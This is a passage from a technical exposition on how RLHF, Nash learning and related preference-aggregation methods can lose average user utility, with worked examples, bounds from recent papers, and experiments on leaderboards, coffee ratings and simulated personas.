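Users make more errors when their preference is weak, so the errors carry information about intensity. In the earlier example where 51% of users prefer y by 0.001 and 49% prefer x by 1, y wins if nobody makes mistakes. With β = 10, the majority picks y only 50.25% of the time and the minority almost never does, so y wins 26% of comparisons. A user can't raise a response's win rate by more than β/4 times the utility she gets from it. A response that does well in comparisons must therefore give utility to at least one user, however many alternatives there are.

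Noise helps only if the developer uses pairwise comparisons. Alipour and Goyal extend the Bradley–Terry model to full rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, in which a user's chance of ranking a response first is proportional to e^(βu). Suppose there are 1,000 responses and everyone values one of them at 1 and the rest at 0. With β = 4, a user ranks the good response first only 5% of the time, because each of the other 999 has a small chance of being ranked first. Random dictatorship then achieves only 1/19 of the optimal average utility, even though all users have the same utilities. In a pairwise comparison, the good response beats any other 98% of the time.

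Plurality, which counts first choices, would get this example right but has similar problems in other cases. Alipour and Goyal show that its distortion can grow with m, up to a limit exponential in β. The distortion of rules that combine first choices with vetoes also grows with m, at least in proportion to β log m.

The number of responses does affect how much data the developer needs. Gölz and colleagues bound the extra loss from a finite sample, which shrinks as she collects more comparisons but is larger when she rarely samples some responses. With 1,000 responses, there are 499,500 pairs whose win rates she might need. A language model can produce far more responses, so in practice she has to predict most win rates from comparisons of other responses.

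### A guarantee without a consistent ranking

Maximal lotteries have the best worst-case guarantee of average utility, but Harsanyi's planner could not hold the group preference behind them. Under that preference, one lottery ranks above another when the first wins more than half of the comparisons between them. In the three-type population, b ranks above a, a above c, and c above b. A planner who maximised the expected value of some function W would need W(b) > W(a) > W(c) > W(b), which is impossible.

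It also violates Pareto indifference. Suppose everyone values x at 1, y at 0.9 and z at 0, with β = 10. A policy that returns x 90% of the time and z otherwise has an expected utility of 0.9, so every user is indifferent between it and always getting y. But its responses win 66% of comparisons with y, because x often beats y and a loss by z counts the same however much worse z is.

This is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem, which concerns what a planner values. Here the planner still values average utility, which satisfies all of the theorem's premises. She uses the pairwise preference only to choose a policy when she can't observe the utilities. The lemma justifies this because a lottery that no alternative beats on win rate can't fall too far below any alternative on average utility.

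Harsanyi would probably have objected to choosing a policy by its worst-case ratio when information is incomplete. In the earlier case of two responses, the special one is worth 0.170 on average and the other 0.083, and the data don't reveal which is which. A planner who thinks the two possibilities equally likely expects 0.126 from either response and from a coin toss between them, so she is indifferent. A planner who wants the best worst-case ratio strictly prefers the coin toss, which loses at most a factor of 1.34 instead of 2.05. Her preference violates independence, as Diamond's did with his coin flip, but her reason is caution about what she doesn't know rather than fairness.

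The cautious approach spares her from assigning probabilities to possible populations. But if she has good evidence about them, from surveys or earlier prompts, ignoring it in favour of a worst-case guarantee seems wasteful.

### Leaderboards

These results apply directly to public rankings of language models, where no reference policy restricts the choice. On Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, a user submits a prompt, sees responses from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site fits a single Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and ranks the language models by their fitted scores. Gölz and colleagues observe that this is the reward-learning step of RLHF with language models in place of responses. The population consists of users paired with prompts, and average utility measures how useful a language model is for a random user with a random task.

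If the site drew each pair of models independently from a fixed distribution, the top model would be the Borda winner, and the bounds would apply. For β = 4.6, another model could be between 3 and 4.7 times as useful in the worst case. Ratios that large are unlikely among leading models. If every model on the list gave every user a utility of at least 0.8, no ratio could exceed 1.25. The bounds are more useful for judging whether a ranking can overlook a model that a minority of users depends on, such as one unusually good at a rare task.

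Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, so the two models in a pair aren't independent draws. Gölz and colleagues prove that for some correlated ways of choosing pairs, the loss has no upper limit, whatever the value of β. It is an open question whether the site's method is close to those cases.

They also ask whether Copeland or maximal lotteries would rank models better. Alipour and Goyal's results partly answer this, since Copeland's worst case is about as bad as Borda's when β is large. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested maximal lotteries on LMArena votes in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to models instead of ranking them. On votes for a fixed set of models from 2025, it put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which left a significant gap for users who wrote in some languages.

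In their worked example, English-speaking users prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish-speaking users have the same preferences except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, again by 80% to 20%, which creates a cycle. If English speakers cast 45% of the votes, the maximal lottery gives models 1 and 3 a probability of 48% each and model 2 the remainder. If they cast 55%, it always selects model 1. This small change in who votes moves about half of the probability and leaves Spanish speakers with model 1, even though they prefer model 3 to it by 80% to 20%.

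The bound of D still holds in both cases, because it applies to the average over all users and not to each group. Khalaf and colleagues propose *robust lotteries*, which maximise the lowest win rate across all user groups and opposing models. On the LMArena data, divided by language, the robust lottery spread its probability over four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4) and raised the lowest win rate across the language groups. Because the guarantee is in win rates, however, it doesn't distinguish a group that slightly prefers another model from one that badly needs it.

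## Bounds when the policy must stay near a reference model

With no limit on how far training can move the policy, RLHF loses at most a factor of 2D in average utility, where D is about β/2 for reliable annotators. But developers usually penalise or cap the KL divergence from the reference policy π₀, and Gölz and colleagues showed that RLHF's worst-case loss can then grow exponentially in β. A 2026 reply traced this growth to a mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the reference policy produces.

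### The best policy within reach

A limit on the policy also limits what any method could have achieved. Gölz and colleagues therefore compare each method with the best policy that obeys the same cap τ:

loss = (highest AvgUtil(π) over all π with KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ τ) / AvgUtil(the method's policy)

Distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations, reference policies and caps.

In the college-application example, the reference policy gives each of the two responses half the time. RLHF with λ = 0.1 turns it into a policy that gives the non-grant response 97% of the time, at a divergence of 0.56 from the reference. The best policy within that divergence gives the grant response 97% of the time. Its average utility is 0.199, compared with 0.161 for the RLHF policy, so RLHF falls short by a factor of 1.23.

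The cap on distance from π₀ has to be the same for every method. If we compared each method's policy only with policies at least as close to π₀, a method that returned π₀ unchanged would have a perfect distortion of 1.

A cap on divergence from π₀ restricts some changes much more than others. Always returning one of two equally likely responses takes a divergence of 0.69, while returning a response half the time when π₀ produces it once in a million takes 6.2. A cap can therefore limit a method to choosing among the responses π₀ already produces, where the fitted reward may be least accurate.

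### Three responses and an exponential loss

Gölz and colleagues prove the exponential bound with two groups of users. Here is a version of their example with β = 10:

| Share of users | Response a | Response b | Response c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 99.98% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

Almost everyone prefers c, so a and b lose nearly all their comparisons with it. But b wins 0.0245% of them, while a wins only 0.0223%. Minority members nearly always pick b over c, but they are indifferent between a and c, so they pick a half the time. This puts b ahead by 0.0100 percentage points. The majority's mild preference for a over b reduces this lead by only 0.0078 points, because the logistic curve is almost flat that far from zero.

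In direct comparisons, a beats b 73% of the time. But if the developer samples c more than about 21,000 times as often as a or b, the comparisons with c dominate and b gets the higher Borda score. At a ratio of 25,000, the fitted reward places c 8.4 above b and b 0.014 above a. This implies that b beats a 50.3% of the time, when the true figure is 27%. No set of rewards can match all three win rates, and Gölz and colleagues explain that the fit sacrifices accuracy on the rarely sampled pair.

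With no cap, this would do no harm, since RLHF would return c. Now suppose the reference policy returns a half the time and b half the time, and almost never returns c. Under a cap of 1, the policy can always return a or always return b, but it can't return c often. RLHF picks b, which delivers 0.0002, a factor of 500 less than the 0.1 that a would have delivered.

For general β, the proof uses a minority of about 10e^(−β) and a majority that values a at 1/β, so the loss is roughly e^β/(10β). At β = 20 that is 2.4 million, while D is only 10. At the more realistic β of 4.6, e^β is only about 100. The same construction, tuned to maximize the loss, then approaches a factor of 11, which is still much worse than the D of 2.34.

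Response c could be sampled heavily because it has many paraphrases. In Gölz and colleagues' full proof, every response is sampled equally often, and c has at least 4e^β copies, or about 88,000 at β = 10.

### Comparisons along a chain

So far the developer has drawn the two responses in each pair independently. If the draws are correlated, RLHF's loss can be unlimited, as noted for leaderboards, even when the cap isn't binding.

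Gölz and colleagues prove this by building a sequence of responses for three equally large groups. Each new response is worth nothing to the group that valued the previous one most, and it gives each of the other two groups slightly less than half of what that group lost. With β = 10, the sequence begins like this:

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average utility | Win rate against the previous response |
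|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | – |
| 2 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 55% |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 58% |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.25 | 63% |

Two groups gain at every step and one loses, so each response beats its predecessor while average utility falls. If the developer almost always compares neighbours in the sequence, the fitted reward rises at every step and RLHF returns the last response. With ten responses, this loses a factor of 2.8 in average utility, and the loss grows without limit as the sequence gets longer.

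Comparing responses 1 and 4 directly would expose the problem, since response 1 wins 61% of the time. But the developer rarely makes that comparison, and the fit gives it almost no weight. A company that only compares each new model's responses with the previous version's would collect data like this. But the construction also needs the losses to rotate among the groups in a particular way, so a chain of comparisons doesn't by itself imply a large loss.

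### Why Nash learning keeps its guarantee

NLHF's distortion stays at D for every reference policy, cap and way of sampling pairs. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues reuse the proof for maximal lotteries, changing only the requirement that both players in the game choose permitted policies.

NLHF's policy then wins at least half of its comparisons, in expectation, against any permitted policy, including π*, the one with the highest average utility. The linearisation lemma gives the factor D as before.

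The proof assumes only that the permitted policies form a convex set that includes its boundary, which ensures that the game has an equilibrium. Gölz and colleagues note that the guarantee therefore holds for other measures of distance, such as χ² divergence. It would also hold if a developer instead capped the probability of every response at 10%.

When the developer uses a penalty instead of a cap, NLHF's policy has at least 1/D of the average utility of any policy that is at least as close to π₀.

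In the three-response example, NLHF depends on a's 73% win rate over b and returns a almost every time. RLHF goes wrong because it scores a and b mainly by their results against c, which the policy can almost never return.

But NLHF needs an estimate of that 73%. If the developer samples c 25,000 times as often as a or b, the pair of a and b comes up about once in 310 million comparisons. In Gölz and colleagues' finite-sample bound, the error term becomes small only when the number of comparisons is large relative to 1/μ_min², where μ_min is the sampling probability of the rarest response. So the guarantee holds for any sampling distribution if the data are unlimited, but with realistic amounts of data the developer has to sample the responses her policy will choose between.

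### Matching the comparisons to the reference policy

Gölz and colleagues pointed out that their exponential bound relies on a large difference between π₀ and μ, the distribution from which the developer draws responses for comparison. They left open how well RLHF performs when π₀ and μ are the same.

In the three-response example, the problem disappears if the developer draws comparisons from the reference policy. If that policy mostly returns a and b, most comparisons are between a and b, and a gets the higher reward. If it mostly returns c, users are already getting the best response.

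The inequality behind the 2D bound shows why matching should help more generally. Averaged over policies, it reads

2(Borda(π) − ½) − (Borda(π*) − ½) ≤ (β/2) · AvgUtil(π) − G(1) · AvgUtil(π*)

where Borda(π) is the average Borda score of the policy's responses. Suppose π has the highest average Borda score of any permitted policy. Its score is then at least that of π*. If μ and π₀ coincide, its score is also at least ½, because π₀ is permitted and wins exactly half of its comparisons with draws from itself. The left side can't be negative, so the loss is at most 2D, as it was with no cap.

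The second step can fail when there is a mismatch. In the three-response example, the typical opponent is c, and every permitted policy loses nearly all its comparisons with c.

This argument covers a method that maximises Borda scores directly, as Gölz and colleagues note IPO does. RLHF maximises the fitted reward, which ranks responses in the same order but spaces them differently. If nearly all of a response's opponents have the same reward, its reward relative to theirs is the log-odds of its Borda score. Raising the score from 99% to 99.9% then adds as much reward as raising it from 50% to 91%. Under a cap, this spacing affects whether RLHF makes a small move towards a very high reward or a larger move towards a moderate one. Gölz and colleagues call this dependence on the size of the rewards a major technical difficulty in bounding RLHF's loss.

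*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 paper by Kazusato Oko, Annie Ulichney, Nika Haghtalab and Han Bao, addresses the open case. It analyses RLHF with clipped rewards, in which the developer replaces any reward beyond a threshold with the threshold itself. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) had already listed clipping and rescaling among the common defences against reward hacking, where training exploits flaws in the reward model.

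Let B be an upper bound on the log of the ratio of a response's probability under μ to its probability under π₀. Oko and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds for several regimes of regularisation strength. In a regime they call representative, RLHF's distortion is of order βB, up to logarithmic factors. If μ and π₀ are the same, the distortion is of order β.

No method can guarantee better than about β/2 from single comparisons, so a bound of order β is optimal up to a constant factor. For RLHF, that factor is at least 2 when β is large, because RLHF can lose a factor of about β even when μ and π₀ match. A developer who matches the distributions may therefore still prefer NLHF, but by a much smaller margin than the 2025 result suggested.

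Mismatch is most harmful at intermediate penalty strengths. For any given population, a very heavy penalty keeps the policy close to π₀, and the best policy that close is hardly any better. With a vanishing penalty, unclipped RLHF moves to the response with the highest Borda score, and the 2D bound applies whatever B is. At intermediate strengths, the policy can move freely among common responses but can't reach rare ones.

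A simple calculation suggests where a factor like B comes from. If we mix a share s of the sampling distribution μ into the reference policy π₀, the mixture's divergence from π₀ is at most sB, so a cap of τ always allows a share of τ/B. With a cap of 1 and B = 20, the policy can return a draw from μ at least 5% of the time. If the responses in μ are good, a method that mixes in this share can't do arbitrarily badly.

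### Reconciling the two results

The two papers agree only if the exponential example has a very large B, or if clipping or the choice of regime excludes it. In the three-response example, B is essentially log(1/ε), where ε is the reference policy's probability of returning c. We can keep everything else fixed, including the cap of 1, and calculate RLHF's loss for different values of ε without any clipping:

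| Reference probability of c | B | RLHF's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7 | 1.02 |
| 2 in a billion | 20 | 1.2 |
| e^(−100) | 100 | 1.8 |
| e^(−1,000) | 1,000 | 5.9 |
| e^(−3,000) | 3,000 | 100 |
| e^(−10,000) | 10,000 | 430 |

The loss is small unless the reference model makes c almost impossible, because c's reward is far higher than b's. In the penalised form, the reward gap of 0.014 between b and a makes b a hundred times as likely as a only if λ is about 0.003. The same λ multiplies the probability of c relative to b by e^(2,800). Unless the reference model makes c less likely than b by more than that factor, the policy moves to c and users are better off. Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimisation can magnify errors that look minor in the reward, but here it also magnifies the effect of c's reward, which is correct.

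Gölz and colleagues' proof requires ε to be below e^(−2/η) for some η no larger than e^(−β), so B exceeds 2e^β, which is about 44,000 at β = 10. With a cap of 1, settling on b uses 0.69 of the permitted divergence, and RLHF uses the remaining 0.31 to return c with a probability of about 0.31/B. Nearly everyone values c at 1, so average utility is at least 0.31/B. The best permitted policy delivers about 1/β, so the loss is at most about 3B/β. The loss can therefore be exponential in β only if B is too, which is consistent with the 2026 bound.

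The proof sketch in the main text of the same paper sets the cap at log 2, or 0.69, which changes the conclusion. Settling on b uses up the whole cap, leaving nothing for c. In this version, B needs to grow only in proportion to β².

In one example, β is 20, the minority is 2 in 100 million, the majority values a at 0.05, and the developer samples c ten billion times as often as a or b. The reference probability of c is e^(−1,000), so B is 1,000. Unclipped RLHF with λ = 0.02 puts nearly all its probability on b, at a divergence just under 0.69 from the reference model. It loses a factor of about 2.3 million, while βB is only 20,000. Raising β widens this gap exponentially.

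Mismatch, as measured by B, therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the clipping or the restriction to a particular regime must also rule this case out. Clipping could easily do so. Suppose the developer raises every reward more than 5 below the top one to exactly 5 below it. In both examples, a and b then have the same reward, so RLHF leaves them equally likely. Users get at least half the utility of a, so the loss is at most about 2. The fitted difference between a and b came from how two very unpopular responses compared with c, and discarding it does little harm.

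Clipping is harmful when the differences it removes are real. If two responses both exceed an upper threshold, RLHF can't favour the better one, even with more data. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) finds a similar effect when developers instead clip the log ratio inside the KL penalty. The resulting bias can persist with unlimited data, and it can be large when the policy often produces responses with extreme log ratios.

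The 2026 result is therefore reassuring for a developer who clips rewards and draws comparisons from the model she is about to tune. It is less reassuring for standard RLHF without clipping, although the known examples of exponential distortion there require a response that dominates the comparisons and that the reference policy almost never produces.

### How large the mismatch might be

Language models routinely assign probabilities as small as e^(−1,000) to responses of several hundred words, because each response is one string among an enormous number. Suppose a developer reuses comparisons collected on an older model, and the new reference policy gives each token of some response a probability 10% lower than the older model did. Over 500 tokens, the log ratio adds up to 53. Two quite similar models can therefore have a large B if we treat every string as a separate response.

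That probably overstates the problem. If users are indifferent among many wordings of the same answer and the reward model scores them equally, tuning multiplies the probability of each wording by the same factor, so we can treat them as one response with their combined probability. Suppose the older model refused a certain request 90% of the time and the new reference policy refuses it once in 10,000 times. The log ratio for refusals is about 9, however many ways there are to phrase a refusal. Real reward scores do depend on wording, length and format, so the relevant B lies somewhere between the two calculations. Neither paper estimates it for a real dataset.

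Comparisons from other companies' models are likely to be worse than comparisons from an earlier version of the same model, because the styles differ more. They are also harder to check. A developer with access to both models can calculate how likely each is to produce a given response, but many companies don't reveal these probabilities.

B is also a maximum over responses, so a single odd response can make it large. In the first three-response example, suppose 1% of the sampled responses come from the reference policy and the rest are c. Then c is only about 200 times as common in the data as a or b, far below the 21,000 needed to reverse the order of a and b. The fitted reward therefore ranks a above b, and the large loss disappears. But B hardly changes, because c is still common in the data and almost absent from the reference policy. A large B therefore shows only that a large loss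 may be possible.

B does not capture every mismatch. Even if a developer samples every response from the right model, the prompts in the comparison data may differ from those users send. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* separates this mismatch in prompts from the mismatch in responses.

Whether the cap binds also depends on current practice. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* reports that developers often dropped the KL penalty when training reasoning models on tasks with checkable answers. As models began to use tools at scale, regularisation returned in a form that limits drift from the distribution that generated the training samples rather than from a fixed reference model. If preference tuning also dropped the penalty, the bounds for a free policy would become the relevant ones, although a short training run also keeps a model fairly close to where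 it started.

The matching condition can fail when a model is tuned in repeated rounds. In the first round, B is zero if the comparisons are sampled from the reference policy. If the developer then makes the tuned model the new reference, the old comparisons no longer match it. The mismatch is largest for the responses whose probabilities changed most in the first round.

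## What reduces the loss, and what has been measured

The factor D is the best guarantee available to a developer who has one comparison from each user, knows nothing about the population and gives everyone the same policy. But a company can often link several answers to the same annotator, and user accounts give it some information about the person asking. Using this information can lower the loss, and so can assuming that people's preferences follow a particular pattern. A few recent experiments have also measured the loss in specific populations.

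### Several answers from one person

Consider again the two responses that tie when β is 4. A 17% minority values y at 1 and y′ at 0, while the majority values y at 0 and y′ at 0.1. Suppose each annotator now chooses between them twice, with independent errors. If p is an annotator's chance of picking y, she picks it both times with probability p². Averaging over annotators gives

share who pick y twice = (average of p)² + variance of p

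Two strangers answer independently, so they both pick y with probability (average of p)², which is 25% here. The same person asked twice picks y both times with probability 30%. The extra five points are the variance of p, which measures how much people differ. If everyone were indifferent, both figures would be 25%.

The developer now knows that the population is divided, but not which response is better. If the minority strongly preferred y′ and the majority slightly preferred y, the average and variance of p would be the same as in the original population. A third answer from each annotator separates these two cases. In the original population, 21.5% of annotators pick y all three times, compared with 17.8% in the reversed one.

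Asking an annotator the same question repeatedly can make a weak preference look strong, because if she remembers her first answer, she will probably repeat it. Linking the same annotator's answers about different pairs avoids this problem. In the earlier example with many responses, two comparisons per user were enough to find the special response. A ranking of three responses also links answers, since one person supplies all three pairwise results. Asking only for the best of three supplies two pairwise results, because the winner beats both of the others.

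To use linked answers across many prompts, a developer must assume something about how a person's preferences over different responses are related. One option is to assume that the population contains a few types, each with its own weights on a shared list of features. Aouad and colleagues note that the data needed to learn such types can grow only polynomially. But the known methods typically require that no type's weights be a combination of the others'. A plausible population with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) would break this condition, because the third set of weights is the sum of the first two.

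Knowing who answered also lets a developer change how much each person's labels count. In the tied example, the average utility gap is 0.087 in favour of y. If the minority supplied 32% of the labels instead of 17%, the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit would recover that gap exactly. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove more generally that such reweighting, done separately for each query, can make RLHF learn any weighted average of people's preferences. With equal weights, at most one set of preferences fits all the win rates. But the result doesn't specify which weights to use. We calculated the 32% from the utilities, which a developer would first have to estimate from the linked answers.

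### Assuming that disagreement is symmetric

A developer who can't link answers may still be willing to assume something about the population. Aouad and colleagues assume that people's utilities for each response are spread symmetrically around the average. They use the fact that, when utility gaps are symmetric, the response with the higher average utility always wins the majority. Their *sign estimator* therefore ignores the size of each win rate and looks only at which side of one half it falls on:

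choose r to maximise the sum, over all comparisons, of sign(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The new objective is the number of comparisons that r ranks correctly minus the number it ranks incorrectly. Standard reward learning also fits win rates, which can lead it to misrank a pair. Under symmetry, the ranking by average utility matches the majority preference on every pair, so it maximises the new objective however often the developer samples each pair.

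In an earlier example, half the population values response x at 6 and the other half at −4, while everyone values y at 0.9 and z at 0. With β = 1 and equal sampling, standard reward learning ranks y first. The sign estimator correctly ranks x first, since x has the highest average utility. But x wins only 50.07% of its comparisons with y, so a developer who looked at that pair alone would need over two million comparisons to distinguish this from a tie.

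In practice the reward model shares information between pairs. Aouad and colleagues prove that if utilities are weighted sums of features, and the compared pairs include small feature differences in every direction, the sign estimator recovers the direction of the average weight vector. They also prove that the angular error shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/3) with n comparisons, so halving it takes roughly eight times as much data.

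The proof of that rate also requires that, along every direction in feature space, some people have preferences close to the average. A population split into two equal blocs can be symmetric and still violate this condition if the blocs are far apart. With enough data, the estimator still finds the right direction for such a population, but the n^(−1/3) guarantee doesn't apply.

The estimator doesn't recover the overall scale of the rewards. With linear utilities this matters little, because changing the scale has the same effect as changing the KL penalty. In general, though, the estimated rewards may be in the right order but spaced incorrectly, and the policy that RLHF produces under a penalty depends on the spacing.

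The sums are also hard to maximise, because a small change in r usually leaves every sign unchanged. Aouad and colleagues replace the sign function with a smooth S-shaped curve that they make steeper during training. They warn against the usual approach of substituting a convex function, because one such function, the logistic loss, would bring back standard reward learning.

Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator with 200 language-model personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini, prompted with a summary of those answers, gave the probability that each persona would prefer one response to the other for 43,834 pairs from an Anthropic dataset on helpfulness. The researchers then fitted a separate weight vector to each persona, treated the average of the 200 vectors as the truth, and generated new comparisons from the fitted personas.

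With 200,000 comparisons, the standard estimate was 63° from the true average direction, compared with 41° for the sign estimator. The standard estimate disagreed with the true average on 11.6% of pairs, and the sign estimator on 8.2%. With 12 times the variance in the personas' preferences, these rates rose to 18.2% and 11.2%.

They also tried a method that uses linked answers, with five comparisons from each sampled annotator. It alternates between sorting annotators into types and fitting a reward function to each type. With two types it did better than standard reward learning, but its performance declined with three or five, and the sign estimator beat it throughout. Splitting the annotators leaves less data for each type, so this result may reflect how hard the fitting is more than how useful it is to know who answered.

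The personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the improvement suggests that the method tolerates some asymmetry. But the disagreement rate counts every pair equally, however much the responses differ in average utility, so it doesn't measure how much average utility the better estimate would gain. The personas' preferences also differed fairly little, with two randomly chosen personas giving preference probabilities 10 percentage points apart on average.

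Symmetry rules out the populations that cause the largest losses, in which a minority has much more at stake than the majority. In the college-application example, the non-grant response wins 59% of the comparisons, so the sign estimator chooses it too. The estimator adds protection only if we have reason to think disagreement is roughly balanced.

### A different policy for each group

A company that knows something about its users can also give different users different policies. Suppose half the users value two responses at 1 and 0, and the other half value them at 0 and 1. Any single policy has an average utility of ½. If the company can tell which type each user is, it can give each user the response they prefer, which raises the average to 1.

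This example comes from *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026), which extends NLHF's guarantee to many groups at once. The developer lists the groups in advance, which can overlap, and must be able to tell which ones each user belongs to during both training and use. The method uses one comparison per user to learn a policy that depends on group membership. As the data grow, the policy's average utility within every group becomes at least 1/D of what the best single permitted lottery would give that group.

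If the groups don't overlap, the developer can run NLHF separately for each. Overlap makes this harder, because a 50-year-old woman who works from home belongs to three groups but can receive only one policy. Training a policy for every combination of memberships would avoid the conflict, but 20 groups have over a million combinations, most of which would have very little data.

Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm, GLHF, instead keeps one lottery and one weight for each group. It gives a user the weighted average of the lotteries for her groups. After she compares two responses, the algorithm shifts each of those lotteries towards the winner and gives more weight to groups whose lotteries appear better than the average she received. The final policy is the average of the policies from all training rounds.

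The proof first shows that, apart from statistical error, no permitted lottery can win more than half of its comparisons with this policy in any group. The linearisation lemma from the analysis of NLHF then applies within each group and gives the factor D.

The amount of data needed grows logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. It also depends on which pairs annotators see. If the developer draws one response in each pair from the current policy and the other at random, the amount grows in proportion to m − 1 for m responses. With uniformly random pairs, it grows in proportion to m(m − 1)/2. For 100 responses, these factors are 99 and 4,950.

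Grouping users doesn't reduce the loss if the groups carry no information about preferences. Suppose a developer groups users by whether their birthday falls on an odd or even date, and preferences don't depend on birthdays. Returning response a to one group and b to the other then gives the same average utility as tossing a coin between a and b for everyone. Any policy that varies with birthdays has the same average utility as some single lottery applied to everyone, so the lower bound of D still applies.

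Informative groups can do much better than D. Let R be the average utility that members would get if each received her own favourite response, minus the average utility of the best single permitted lottery for the group. Brodkey and colleagues show that

average utility in the group ≥ best single lottery's average − (D − 1) · R − statistical error

If all members share a favourite and the KL cap allows the policy to always return it, R is zero and the loss disappears as the data grow. Approximate agreement is enough for a good bound. Suppose 90% of a group values x at 1 and y at 0, while the other 10% has the opposite values. The best lottery always returns x and gives an average value of 0.9, so R is 0.1. With β = 4, the policy's average value is at least 0.79, so the loss is at most 1.14 instead of 2.07.

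In the college-application example, grouping students by family income would let the company give each group its favourite response, raising average utility from 0.20 under the best single policy to 0.36. But the company would have to know family income, which students may not want to disclose. Grouping by age would probably achieve very little. The guarantee also covers only the average within each group, so it doesn't protect a small minority inside a group the developer has listed.

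When groups overlap, the developer should include the whole population as one of the groups. Suppose there are three equally large sets of users, and everyone values response a at 1 and b at 0. One listed group contains the first two sets and another contains the last two. A policy that returns a only to the middle set gives each group half of what it could have had, but gives the population only a third. The group averages overstate the policy's value to the population because the middle set counts towards both.

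### Coffee and the colour of the sky

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on ratings from the Great American Coffee Taste Test. They set aside 375 respondents to help choose the groups, leaving 3,369 who had each rated four coffees from 1 to 5. They converted these ratings to utilities from 0 to 1. The groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people who rated their own coffee expertise as low or middling, parents, and people who work from home.

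Each person in the training data supplied one simulated comparison. The coffee she had rated higher won, and a coin toss broke ties. The reference policy served the four coffees equally often, and a KL cap of 0.5 meant no policy could serve one coffee more than about 73% of the time. The researchers trained on 90% of the people and measured average utility on the rest, repeating this over 100 splits with 50 runs each.

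In a second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing 16 personas that differed in age, education, technical background and preferred style. Two of the answers were wrong. The researchers combined the ratings into 1,497 artificial respondents and again simulated one comparison from each respondent used for training.

For each run, they recorded the largest loss in any of the six groups, measured against the best single permitted lottery for that group. The means of these figures were:

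| Method | Coffee ratings | Synthetic ratings of answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Reference policy, without training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Running GLHF without groups shows that most of the improvement comes from using group membership. In the coffee study, GLHF with groups and NLHF differed by 0.20 (approximate 95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.25).

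NLHF did worse than no training on this measure. It raised average utility for the coffee drinkers as a whole, but by shifting towards coffees that several groups liked less. When Brodkey and colleagues loosened the cap on NLHF's policy, the population as a whole did better, but people over 45, women and people with less expertise did worse. In the synthetic study, training was clearly worthwhile, partly because the reference policy gave a wrong answer a third of the time.

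The coffee gains were small for the population as a whole. The loss was 0.992 for GLHF with groups and 1.005 for NLHF, where a value below 1 means the policy beat the best single lottery. NLHF was therefore close to the best policy for the average coffee drinker, and adding groups mostly changed how well the policy served particular people.

The researchers chose the groups after exploring the coffee data, partly because those groups' preferences differed from everyone else's. The confidence intervals don't account for this choice, so we shouldn't expect gains of the same size for groups chosen without looking at the ratings. The comparison also doesn't show that GLHF beats other methods that use group membership.

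The main results use choices without errors, for which D is infinite, but the trained methods ranked similarly with noisy choices. With β = 4, the worst-group loss in the coffee study was 1.09 for GLHF with groups and 1.27 for NLHF. For the synthetic ratings, it was 1.06 for GLHF with groups and 1.32 for NLHF.

These losses are all well below the 2.07 that D allows at β = 4, but the experiment could hardly produce large ones. With four drinkable coffees and a tight cap, even an untrained policy loses only a factor of 1.12 in its worst group. The ratios also depend on treating the lowest rating as zero utility, and they would be closer to 1 if that rating had positive utility.

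GLHF did better here than its finite-sample theorem guarantees. With four coffees and about 3,000 comparisons, the theorem's error term for people aged 45 or over is larger than 1 at 95% confidence. No winning margin can exceed 1, so the guarantee is useless for this group. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 1.4 million comparisons. The guarantee is therefore useful only for very large datasets, and for smaller ones a developer has to rely on tests like these.

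### Preferences estimated from real choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues started from choices people had actually made. Their four datasets cover kidney allocation, the distribution of donated food, trolley problems from the Moral Machine project, and language model responses. The last, Community Alignment, has enough comparisons from individual annotators to estimate separate preferences for 2,387 people.

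They described each option by 5 to 20 features and fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices. For the language-model responses, they reduced a text encoder's output to 15 interpretable features. They then calculated how much each person gained over a random choice under several ways of combining the estimated preferences.

On the Community Alignment dataset, gains varied widely between annotators. According to their estimated preferences, some did worse than they would have under random choice, even when the model maximised average utility. The same was true of RLHF and random dictatorship.

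The researchers also maximised average utility subject to a minimum gain for every person, which is equivalent to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the minimum. In the earlier example, person A likes detail, person B dislikes it and both like caution. Maximising the sum gives A a gain of 0.625 and B nothing. If B must gain at least 0.1, the best model returns the more detailed response 80% of the time instead of always. A's gain then falls by 0.15 to 0.475, while B's rises from 0 to 0.1.

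On Community Alignment, these minimums removed the harm but lowered the average gain, and stricter minimums lowered it further. A small number of people accounted for this reduction, because accommodating their unusual preferences changed what the model returned to everyone else. Whether that is a good trade depends partly on how accurately their preferences were estimated. An annotator who misunderstood the task would also seem to have unusual preferences, and accommodating her would make everyone else worse off for the sake of a preference she doesn't have.

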